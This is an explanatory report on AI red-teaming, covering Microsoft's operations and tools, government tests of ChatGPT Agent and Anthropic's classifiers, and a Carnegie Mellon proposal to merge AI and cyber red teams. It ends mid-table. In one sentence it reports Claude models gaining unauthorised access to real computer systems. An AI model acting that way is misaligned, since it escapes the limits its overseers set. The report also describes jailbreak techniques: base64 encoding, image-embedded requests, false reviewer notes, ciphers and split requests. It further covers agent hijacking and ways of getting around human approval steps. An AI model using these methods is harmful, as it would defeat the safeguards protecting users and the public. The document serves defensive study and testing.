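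Two questions help the team choose impacts. The first is what the system can do. Large models can often read text in encodings such as base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so an attacker may be able to hide a forbidden request this way. A small model may not understand the encoding, in which case testing it for this attack would waste time. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 language models, the larger ones also generally followed instructions better, which may have made them easier to jailbreak.

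The other question is where people will use the system. A model that invents details may do little damage as a creative-writing assistant but could endanger patients if a hospital uses it to summarise their records.

Testers who work backwards can only start from damage they have imagined. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that anticipating impacts is often difficult. They also want red teams to explore unfamiliar abilities and define new kinds of harm that existing benchmarks don't measure. Working backwards suits that exploration less well, since testers may not know the impact until they have seen the system behave strangely.

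### Five operations in the same scheme

The paper gives a record for each of the five operations, summarised here in general terms:

| Operation | Actor | What the testers did | Recorded weakness | Recorded impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image jailbreak | Hostile user | Put a forbidden request inside an image | Insufficient safety training | Illegal content |
| Automated scam | Scammer | Connected a jailbroken language model to speech software | Insufficient safety training | A victim loses money or has their identity stolen |
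| Distressed user | User in distress | Held conversations in that role | Improper safety training | Possible harm to the user's mental health |
| Gender bias | Average user | Requested images of people without stating their gender | Model bias | Images that may reinforce stereotypes |
| Request forgery | Hostile user | Sent a crafted video file | CWE-918 | Unauthorised access privileges |

The entries in the weakness column are very uneven. "Insufficient safety training" does little more than restate that the model failed, while CWE-918 is a known type of software flaw, which gives an engineer an idea of where to look.

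The image jailbreak involved a vision language model, which accepts an image and text and replies in text. The model usually refused when the testers typed a request for help with something illegal, but often complied when they placed the request on an image. SC Media reports that the published example concerned identity theft. The model's safeguards worked much better for text than for images, so a team that tested only typed prompts would have judged it far safer than it was.

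The attack was also simple. Much academic work on fooling models uses gradients, which show how small changes to an input would move the model's output. Computing them takes a lot of processing and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Giovanni Apruzzese and others of 100 web pages that seemed to have evaded a phishing detector. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching company logos. The team therefore recommends trying simple methods first. That advice depends on simple methods continuing to work. Bullwinkel and colleagues say attackers neglect more demanding methods because jailbreaking takes little effort, so better defences could change what attackers do.

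In the scam operation, the testers wanted to know whether a state-of-the-art language model could persuade people to do risky things. They jailbroke the model into accepting a scammer's objective and gave it information about persuasion techniques. They then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that a person could talk with it. This produced a working demonstration of an automated scam, built entirely from readily available parts. The paper reports no trial on members of the public, so it does not estimate how many people would have believed the scam. The financial loss listed in the impact field is a possible consequence.

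A fixed benchmark easily misses this kind of harm. It might check whether a model will write a fraudulent message, but the danger here came from connecting the model to a voice and letting it respond to the victim. Better safety training could make this model refuse, but it wouldn't stop the scammer from trying another one.

One operation, which involved no attacker, tested how a chatbot responded to distressed users as a conversation developed. Testers held long conversations with it in roles including someone who had lost a loved one, someone looking for mental-health advice and someone who said they intended to hurt themselves.

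The team was developing guidelines for such tests with Microsoft researchers and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe a scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour by the system, and sort the possible effects on the user by severity. They give testers a firmer basis for judging a reply than a feeling that it was cold. The published account doesn't report how often the chatbot responded badly.

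The record for this operation also shows that security terms can describe harm poorly. It lists the tactic as "defense evasion" and the technique as role-playing. The testers were playing a role, but the person they imitated had no defence to evade. A developer who read only those fields might think the test simulated a user trying to trick the chatbot, when it was meant to simulate a sincere one.

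### The secretary and the video server

The remaining two operations differ most in what it takes to prove the problem and repair it.

One operation concerned an AI service that processes video and used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for handling audio and video. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request on their behalf. The server can often reach parts of a company's internal network that the attacker's own computer can't.

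The testers scanned the services that the application used, sent one of them a crafted video file, and checked the responses for details of internal resources. The flaw could have let an attacker gain privileges inside the system. Engineers fixed it by updating FFmpeg and moving it to an isolated environment with no access to network resources. The isolation limits the damage if someone later finds another flaw in FFmpeg.

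This operation involved an AI product but no weakness in its model. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention a similar case, in which researchers reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of the pieces in which the services sent them. Safety training would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in how the services transmitted their answers.

The other operation tested a text-to-image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts that described people without giving their genders, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand. The paper prints four sample images but no totals. A Microsoft summary for business readers gives the example of a generator that depicts secretaries only as women and bosses only as men.

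An invented result shows what 50 images can tell a tester. Suppose that 40 of them depict the secretary as a woman and the boss as a man. The observed rate is 40/50, or 80%. A second batch of 50 would probably give a slightly different number, so the tester also needs an interval for the generator's underlying rate. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

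where p is the observed rate, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The pattern is clearly common, but the tester can't say whether it appears in two thirds of images or nearly nine tenths. If 160 of 200 images had shown it, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%, at the cost of labelling four times as many images by hand.

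The interval accounts only for random variation among the images generated from this prompt. It doesn't account for other wordings or for mistakes by the people who label the images.

It also doesn't tell the tester what the rate should be. One could argue for 50%, because the prompt gives no reason to prefer either gender, or argue that the images should match the workforce. If 90% of secretaries in some country are women (another invented figure), a generator that draws women 80% of the time shows too many by the first standard and too few by the second. A third view is that copying the workforce is itself the problem, because it teaches users to expect the same arrangement. Generating more images wouldn't settle which view is right, so the company has to choose a standard and defend it.

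Engineers don't need such an argument to agree that the video server has a flaw, because nobody thinks strangers should be able to send requests from inside the company's network. They can agree on this before they know how many attackers have tried it. They can also install a newer version and send the same file again to check the repair. The image generator has no equivalent update. Its developers might retrain it on different images or have other software reword users' prompts, but they would then have to measure the rate again and check that they hadn't distorted something else.

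### Why harm findings are often rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons why responsible-AI harms are harder to assess than ordinary security flaws. A tester who finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer may not know how likely it is to do so again. The tester has little insight into why the prompt worked, so can't easily predict which others would. People may also disagree about whether the answer was harmful, so the team needs a detailed policy for judging it. Ordinary security flaws can usually be reproduced and explained, and their severity is easier to assess.

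The rate matters for different reasons depending on the harm. Stereotyping shows up only across a set of images. One image of a woman taking notes for a man shows nothing wrong, because some secretaries are women and some bosses are men, but a set can show that the generator hardly ever reverses the roles. With encouragement of self-harm, a single reply is already a failure. The developer can use the rate to estimate how many users are likely to see such a reply and to check whether a repair has reduced the danger.

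Some security findings about language models are also rates. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* announced RAMPART, a tool that tests AI agents. It can run a test many times and count it as passed if, for example, the agent acts safely in at least 80% of runs.

That threshold is less strict than it sounds. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, an attacker who sends ten emails has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once. An 80% pass mark might be tolerable for an agent that sometimes gives a meeting the wrong title, but it would be reckless for one that can send out a customer database. Microsoft gives 80% only as an example, and a team using the tool would have to set the threshold according to the impact of a successful attack.

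### Experts, graders and the people who read the output

Testing at this scale requires more prompts than people can write and more replies than they can read. In February 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, an open-source program that the red team uses heavily. A tester starts with an objective, such as getting a chatbot to produce hate speech. PyRIT supplies or generates prompts and can alter them, for instance by encoding them. It can also run attacks over several turns and score the replies. Testers can add support for attacks and products that the tool doesn't yet cover.

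PyRIT lets testers repeat an attack enough times to estimate how often it succeeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that, like other attack software, it can also help people with bad intentions, because it can use powerful models that lack the usual safeguards to jailbreak other models automatically. They argue that it should be released because other organisations need the same help to find weaknesses in their own systems.

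AI graders work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech or sexually explicit material. They are less reliable in specialised fields, where a grader might detect that a reply discusses a dangerous chemical but not whether the procedure would work. The team has therefore brought in experts for several operations when neither its own members nor an AI grader could assess the risk.

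Grading errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which 10 are harmful, and the grader catches 9 of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 59 replies, so the tester will report a harm rate of nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%. Testing a million replies would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct this error.

Microsoft says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it compares labels from its AI graders with labels from people and adjusts the graders' instructions accordingly. This is the right kind of check, though it depends on the human labels being correct. The following year, Microsoft disclosed that its researchers had found significant validity gaps in AI grading and in metrics that red teams commonly use. They also found that common methods can lead to unreliable conclusions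 about whether a system is safe.

Language and culture create similar difficulties. According to Microsoft, the red team's members speak 17 languages between them. Developers had done the later stages of the Phi-3.5 models' training only in English, but when the team tested the models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. This is encouraging for those widely used languages, but it is much weaker evidence about languages with little training text, or about remarks that are harmless in one country and an incitement in another.

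Microsoft has since brought in more outsiders. Its 2026 report counts ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming, and eight firms and government institutes with specialist knowledge of severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance, which has given money without conditions to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join operations directly. Microsoft says it is doing this because no single internal team can have all the necessary knowledge of languages, regions and technical fields.

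Someone still has to read what the systems produce, and testers may see far more violent, abusive or otherwise disturbing material than most people do. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teams need mental health resources and procedures that let members step away when necessary. They say that Microsoft's team draws on and contributes to research into wellbeing, but they don't describe its procedures. Automated grading can spare testers some of this reading, but it could leave them with a worse selection, since the replies that a machine can't judge may include those that take longest to read and think about.

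The need for human judgement therefore conflicts with the need to protect testers. One of the paper's questions for testers is whether a reply makes them uncomfortable. A tester who has read hundreds of such replies may no longer notice the discomfort, so regular breaks can improve the findings as well as help the tester.

### Who fixes the findings

The red team identifies risks, and the product teams fix them. Microsoft uses its central red team for the systems and models it considers riskiest. For the rest, product teams generally do their own red-teaming, with guidance and tools from the specialists, and Microsoft reviews the results before launch. The central team is independent of the product teams, so its members don't have to criticise software they wrote or delay a launch they are responsible for.

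When testers find a harm, Microsoft often measures how widespread it is before fixing it. For example, a tester may find one conversation in which a chatbot responds badly to a grieving user. Microsoft can then automate the measurement by having one AI model play the user and another label the chatbot's replies according to instructions that human experts wrote. The resulting rate helps the product team decide what to do, and the team can measure it again after a change.

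While training its Phi-3 models, Microsoft used what it calls a break-fix cycle, in which testers looked for failures, developers made changes, and the testers tried again. More than one round is necessary because a repair may fail to stop a closely related attack or may create a new problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore suggest that purple-teaming, in which attack and defence proceed together, may work better than a single test followed by repairs.

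When a team retests a system for harm, an apparent improvement may be due to chance. The invented generator described earlier produced the stereotyped arrangement in 40 of 50 images. If it did so in 33 of 50 after retraining, the rate would have fallen from 80% to 66%. But a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine even if the retraining had changed nothing. The product team should test more images before concluding that the retraining worked.

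Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-1, launched in autumn 2025, went through such rounds during development. Its developers first tested the model without external safeguards and found that it could produce some harmful images. They added filters for prompts and images, tested again with hostile prompts, and added more detectors for the remaining borderline cases. They then tested the model on a public benchmarking platform.

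A final review concerned child safety. The testers noticed that the model could draw children when a prompt only implied them, such as a request for people jumping on a trampoline. The developers made the filter more sensitive, so it blocked more images, including some harmless ones. They accepted this because the harm was so serious.

Before launching the next version, MAI-Image-2, the developers reviewed more than 2,000 generated images by hand. Microsoft reports that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful and that those were ambiguous, for example a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. It doesn't give the number, which is odd because its own red team explains clearly why harm has to be measured as a rate. Either three or thirty harmful images in 2,000 could seem like very few, but a service that makes a million images a day would produce 1,500 harmful ones a day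 at the first rate and 15,000 at the second.

With RAMPART, engineers can turn an attack that the red team has found on an agent into an automatic test that runs whenever they change the code. They treat a failed test like any other bug. The tool is built on PyRIT, which helps specialists explore finished systems, but it is meant for people who are still building theirs. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, RAMPART came from the AI red team, and Microsoft used it internally before releasing it.

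These tests check what the agent does, including which tools it uses and what changes as a result. They are especially suitable for security failures, because a team can state in advance what the agent must not do, such as send a certain file. A test for stereotyping or for bad advice to a grieving person would still need a standard and someone or something to apply it. So far, the tool's most developed tests are for indirect prompt injection.

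Microsoft also admits that red teams often find problems too late, when developers have built most of the system and may have to redesign it. Microsoft's most expensive safety failures usually begin with design mistakes, such as giving an agent a tool without considering what could go wrong. Microsoft released a companion tool, Clarity, in which developers answer questions about a system's purpose and possible failures before they write any code. This resembles the older method of writing abuse cases.

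### What agents added

In April 2025 the red team published a list of ways AI agents can fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) covers both safety and security. The team began with failures it found in Microsoft's own agents, then worked with other groups in the company to extend the list.

The second version of the taxonomy, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), draws on another year of tests and adds seven kinds of failure. Several arise because an agent trusts material from elsewhere. For example, it may follow misleading instructions in a tool's description or believe another agent that overstates its authority. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen may obey text that a person wouldn't notice. Another category covers agents that reveal how they work, including which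 tools they have and when they must ask for approval. Such a leak is mostly embarrassing in a simple chatbot, but with an agent it can help an attacker plan the next step.

The testers most consistently exploited a failure that was already on the first list. Many agents ask a person for approval before doing something important, and the testers often found ways around this. They sometimes relied on people growing tired of approving things, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need approval. In several operations, the attack succeeded without any human action after the user started the agent.

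Attacks spread over many steps are hard to record as well as to stop. A false statement early in a session may influence a decision much later, although nothing looks wrong at either point. A tester who examined only the last exchange would miss the cause. The original scheme can record such an attack because it allows several techniques and weaknesses in one finding, but the procedure has to describe the whole session.

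Microsoft describes the frequency of bypassed approvals as "very high" but gives no figures. It says that some predictions from the first version were wrong but doesn't identify them. The seven additions mostly concern attackers, and none is mainly about bias or a distressed user, so Microsoft's published work on agents leans towards security, as NVIDIA's has. Microsoft has continued to work on harm elsewhere. Its new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires products to discourage emotional entanglement with users and gives young people extra protection.

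The findings about approval also apply to Microsoft's own products. Copilot Cowork, which became generally available in June 2026, can send email and manage calendars for office workers. Microsoft's reviewers worked with the AI red team to identify Cowork's main risks, including jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection and harmful content. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It can use only the data and functions available to the user, which would limit the damage if a tired employee clicked "approve" without reading the request.

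## Government and company tests of ChatGPT Agent in 2025

In 2025 two government bodies tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, looked for ways an attacker could take over a user's session. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to get past the safeguards that stop the product from helping someone make a biological weapon. The work was voluntary. NIST had announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

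Most of the public information about these tests comes from OpenAI, whose product was being tested, and the main account is its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The British and American statements are both short, and the British one, UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, refers readers to the companies for details. Both bodies therefore endorse OpenAI's account in general terms, but OpenAI chose which findings to publish.

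### What the agent could do for a user, or to one

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), a user could ask the agent to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. The agent worked on its own virtual computer, with web browsers and a terminal for running code. Users could connect it to their Gmail accounts. When a website required a password, the user took over the browser, logged in and handed control back.

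A hostile web page that might make an ordinary chatbot give a wrong answer could make an agent with access to an inbox and logged-in websites send private mail to a stranger or place an order in the user's name. CAISI calls this kind of attack on an agent "agent hijacking", a form of indirect prompt injection.

CAISI and UK AISI had already worked together on agent hijacking. For CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, they tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The red-teamers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back for testing. The model's good score against old attacks was therefore a poor guide to how it would cope with a determined adversary.

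OpenAI required ChatGPT Agent to ask the user before buying anything or sending an email, and made it pause on sensitive websites if the user stopped watching. OpenAI also restricted the terminal's network access and turned off ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model itself resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive information and send it out, compared with 75% for one version of its predecessor, Operator. Those figures don't account for the filters and confirmations around the model.

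### Two software flaws and a hijacked model

CAISI's team combined experts in cybersecurity and AI agent security. They used early access from OpenAI to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. They found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

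CAISI at first thought that the product's other security measures made the flaws impossible to exploit. (CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers in *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) On further analysis, CAISI's team found that it could get around those measures by also hijacking the agent. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time.

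OpenAI doesn't describe the software flaws, but they could give an attacker control of the session only if the attacker first got past the product's defences. Hijacking the agent provided a way past them. A hijack alone could still have done damage, but the attacker would have been limited to actions the agent could perform and would not refuse.

This is better evidence for joint teams than NVIDIA's general argument that colleagues learn from each other. A security tester working alone might have reported the two flaws as unexploitable, and a prompt specialist might have reported a hijack without knowing what an attacker could do with it. But this is only one case, and nobody tested whether two separate teams given the same product would have missed the attack.

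A success rate of about 50% is high for an attack that gives someone else control of a user's accounts. Repeating the attack would help more if it failed at random than if it always failed in certain situations. CAISI's earlier experiments suggest that repeated attempts aren't independent. CAISI tried attacks with five different malicious goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to almost 100%, so some attacks must have kept failing. The chain of exploits against ChatGPT Agent might have worked half the time in every situation, or nearly always in half of them. OpenAI doesn't say which, or how many attempts the figure is based on.

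CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI doesn't say which part it repaired. Fixing the two software flaws would have stopped this attack, but the agent could still have obeyed other hidden instructions.

### The British test of biological safeguards

UK AISI began its work in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that get a model to answer forbidden questions across a whole subject. These matter more than one successful prompt because someone making a weapon would need help with many steps, which OpenAI expected to take weeks or months.

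A jailbreak had to get through several safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, practical advice on risky biology. A fast classifier then picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a slower monitor, a reasoning model that decided whether the user could see the answer. OpenAI also looked for suspicious accounts and banned them. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the monitor flagged about 84% of the content it should have, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable.

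The testers combined skills in AI red-teaming and biosecurity, and they received far more help than a real attacker would. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of the usual refusals, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could read the monitor's reasoning to learn why it had missed or caught an attempt. OpenAI also switched off individual protections for them, including account bans.

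The British testers gave up some realism to find more weaknesses in the time available. As OpenAI points out, some of the failures would have been much harder for an ordinary user to discover. They still needed fixing, because a patient attacker may eventually work out what the testers were told.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers tried again after each set of changes. The system card for ChatGPT Agent, published in July, reports four rounds of testing and seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI says it patched all seven.

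Other outsiders tested the same safeguards, and OpenAI opened a bug bounty to selected researchers. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three attacks that got through some layers of the safeguards but none that got through all of them. The versions tested differed, so this result isn't directly comparable with the government's seven attacks, but it fits the view that testers find more when they have inside knowledge and repeated rounds of testing.

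Some of the problems UK AISI found in its misuse test were close to ordinary security flaws. Faults in the product's configuration let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation, and retraining the model to refuse more often wouldn't have closed those gaps. The American security test, meanwhile, needed to manipulate the model to succeed.

### How the two tests differed

| | US security test | UK test of biological safeguards |
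|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An outsider attacking the user | A user seeking forbidden help |
| Likely victim | The user | People outside the conversation |
| Expertise | Cybersecurity and AI-agent security | AI red-teaming and biosecurity |
| Proof of success | A working attack that takes over a session | One method that draws out forbidden answers to many questions |
| Published result | Two flaws in one attack, with about 50% success | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
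| Repair | Within one business day | Repeated rounds over several months |

The American result was easier to prove, because taking control of someone else's session is clear evidence of a security flaw. A biological jailbreak produces text, and someone with the right training has to decide whether the text is dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that experts don't fully agree on what to restrict, because much of the same knowledge is useful for vaccines and other medical research.

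A jailbreak shows that the safeguards can fail, but not that the user could cause biological harm, which would still require laboratory work. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and applied its strictest biological safeguards as a precaution. In a separate experiment, OpenAI gave hour-long quizzes about two biological agents to people with scientific training outside biology. On one quiz, those using ChatGPT Agent averaged 50.5% and those without any language model averaged 44.7%. On the other, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%, respectively. OpenAI designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, and the participants used a version with safeguards, so the results don't show what a persistent person with a working jailbreak could learn.

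The tests also differed in what counted as a fix. CAISI's attack was a specific sequence, so OpenAI could check whether it still worked. UK AISI could always look for another jailbreak, so the aim became to make the next one harder to find and easier to notice. OpenAI reported that, by the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got a real user banned before finishing.

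OpenAI applied that reasoning when it released GPT-5. In the model's system card, it disclosed that one of UK AISI's jailbreaks still evaded every layer and was "being patched". It relied on the flags and bans to stop anyone else from developing the same attack. This judgement is defensible, but it gives weaker assurance than a repair because it assumes that attackers have to practise where OpenAI can see them.

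An attacker might practise on another company's model instead. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* provides some evidence on whether that would work. It covers a public contest whose data CAISI and UK AISI helped to analyse. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks that beat weaker models were less likely to work on robust ones. This suggests that practising on an easy target has limited value. However, the contest tested agent hijacking, and biological jailbreaks may behave differently.

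### One assessment or two

On the published evidence, CAISI and UK AISI ran two separate tests of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI describes two projects with different teams, dates and targets, and neither government published a combined report. The partners' work overlapped, because OpenAI had also given CAISI early access to test the biological safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the evaluations as completed "in partnership with" UK AISI, which makes them sound like a single exercise.

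Together, the two tests gave OpenAI a wider view of the product than either would have alone. One concerned hijacking of the agent, which could expose a user's email, and the other concerned users seeking help with biological weapons. Even a perfect defence against one of these risks would not prevent the other. OpenAI also says it used lessons from its earlier work on biological misuse to design the agent's other safeguards.

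Separate tests can still miss attacks that combine the weaknesses each one looks for. OpenAI's list of ways to get around the biological safeguards includes agent hijacking and account takeover. If someone sent forbidden requests through a victim's account, the warnings would point to the victim, and banning that account wouldn't stop the person responsible. OpenAI doesn't report that either government team tried such an attack.

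### Anthropic's work with the same bodies

The same day, Anthropic published a similar account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both governments tested the same safeguard, the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This was closer to a joint assessment than the work on ChatGPT Agent, but it was narrower. Anthropic doesn't mention any attack that relied on an ordinary software flaw.

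Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. The testers also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close, which a refusal alone would not show.

The testers found that they could get material past an early classifier by adding a false note saying that a person had already reviewed it. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the false-note weakness and improved its filters against the disguises. For one universal jailbreak, Anthropic decided that blocking the single attack would leave similar ones open, so it redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class. A developer who only counts closed reports would count the patch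 and the redesign equally, although the redesign should also protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

The government teams also built software that improves an attack through repeated trials, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Automated testing itself needs limits. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

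### Further tests in 2026

In early 2026, CAISI described a contest in which Gray Swan, an AI security company, had invited the public to try to hijack 13 leading models acting as agents that wrote code, used tools or operated computers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and every model failed at least once. Some failed far more often than others, and the more capable models weren't consistently more secure.

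In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

CAISI and UK AISI both tested GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in April 2026. CAISI assessed its abilities in cybersecurity and biology, while UK AISI assessed its cyber abilities and the safeguards against their misuse. With its refusals reduced, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and UK AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.

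UK AISI's red-teamers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response. It reports that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other external testing campaigns. UK AISI couldn't confirm that the changes stopped its own attack, because the version OpenAI sent for retesting had a configuration problem.

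## The Carnegie Mellon proposal to merge AI and cyber red teams

CAISI's testers took over ChatGPT Agent sessions by combining two software flaws with a hijack of the model. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) want red teams to look for such combined attacks routinely. They regard AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming, the older practice aimed at computers and networks, and propose merging the two kinds of team.

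The proposal appeared in a position paper in September 2025. Most of the paper's seven authors work at Carnegie Mellon University, several of them at its Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense funds. The institute published a guide to coordinated disclosure in 2017, so its researchers know the customs of computer security well and have some reason to favour them. Three of the seven had already written *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* with other colleagues (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which said it was still unclear what AI red-teaming meant and how it related to conventional red-teaming.

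### The argument step by step

The case for merging has six steps:

1. A red team's job is to imitate real attackers.
2. Real attackers take the easiest way in, whether it leads through the model or through ordinary software.
3. Most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software.
4. A team that attacks only the model, or only the software, therefore imitates attackers badly.
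5. Cyber red teams already have threat models, rules of engagement, disclosure procedures and tools, which AI red teams mostly lack.
6. Extending what exists is easier, faster and cheaper than starting again.

Suppose a thief wants the customer records behind a bank's chatbot. He could spend a week writing prompts to trick the chatbot into revealing them, but if the database still has its default password, he will log in with that instead. A tester who knows only how to attack with prompts might report that the chatbot resisted every attempt, and the bank would wrongly conclude that its records were safe.

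The first four steps show that a team needs both sets of skills, but not which profession should absorb the other, because an AI red team that hired some network attackers would meet that need equally well. The claim that AI red-teaming belongs under cyber red-teaming depends on the last two steps, about maturity and cost. In practice, Sinha and colleagues accept either a cyber team with added AI expertise or an AI team with added security expertise.

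The maturity Sinha and colleagues have in mind includes the use of threat models, which describe who might attack, what they want, what resources they have and how they usually work. A cyber red team writes a threat model before it starts, then tries to behave like the attacker described. Sinha and colleagues complain that jailbreak research often doesn't specify the attacker. A researcher may report a slightly higher success rate at getting forbidden instructions out of a model without asking whether anyone would bother when a web search finds the same instructions.

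The proposal also argues that cyber red teams should be able to take on AI because they have already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and network-connected household devices. This precedent supports the merger for security flaws, but less so for other harms. The internet also brought harassment and hate speech, and the companies that dealt with them mostly hired content moderators rather than giving the work to their cyber red teams.

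The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had made a related argument in 2024. Its *AI Red Teaming* told people who evaluate AI to build on more than forty years of software testing and "avoid reinventing the wheel". However, CISA classes AI red-teaming as a form of testing and evaluation, which covers safety as well as security. That is a broader category than cyber red-teaming, because a tester can check whether a system gives bad medical advice without imagining an attacker.

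### The comparison of 99 and 69 papers

The main evidence for the merger is a literature review by several of the same researchers, which covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. They recorded which stages of a red-team exercise each paper mentioned.

All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component. None described planning the exercise with the owner, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The 69 cyber papers covered the stages of an exercise much better, but none described a team exploiting an AI component.

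*What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, from the security firm Adversa AI, gives further figures from the review. It reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers tested only direct prompts, about 5% looked at the databases from which applications retrieve documents, and 1% looked at training data. Only eight reported telling the affected company about the flaw. These figures are second-hand and come from a firm that sells security testing for AI. Adversa AI also says that 85% of AI red-teaming is devoted to jailbreaks, which doesn't obviously fit with 93 of 99, so the figures should be taken as approximate.

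If the 99 papers were a random sample, finding none that describes a given missing stage would suggest, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 3% of all such papers do. None of the 69 cyber papers describes attacks on AI components, which gives a corresponding limit of about 4%. The two groups of writers evidently give little attention to each other's subject.

But these percentages describe papers, which are a poor sample of what red teams do. An academic who studies a jailbreak may work alone through a public interface, with no owner to negotiate with and no network to scan. Company red teams do negotiate and scan, but they publish little, and what they publish may leave out the preparations. Microsoft's and CAISI's testers both did work that appears in none of the 99 papers. Microsoft's testers scanned an AI video service and exploited its outdated copy of FFmpeg, and CAISI's testers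 studied ChatGPT Agent before the attack and exploited its software.

The neat division between the groups may also result partly from how the papers were sorted. If the reviewers classed a paper as AI red-teaming because it attacked a model, no paper in the cyber group could have attacked one, whatever its authors' profession. The count is good evidence that the two literatures developed separately, but it doesn't show how many red teams already combine the skills or whether those teams find more problems.

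The comparison of tools has dated in a similar way. Security testers have Kali Linux and Metasploit, free collections of attack software that people have maintained for years. Sinha and colleagues describe AI tools as mostly research code that few people keep up to date and that focuses on the model. Much academic code may be poorly maintained, but Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak are free, and the companies' own teams use them. The criticism that AI tools focus on the model holds up better, because neither PyRIT nor garak was built to find a password left on a server.

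### Three layers of risk

A cyber red team that took on AI systems would have to deal with risks outside its usual work. Sinha and colleagues arrange the risks in three layers:

| Layer | Examples | What the red team needs |
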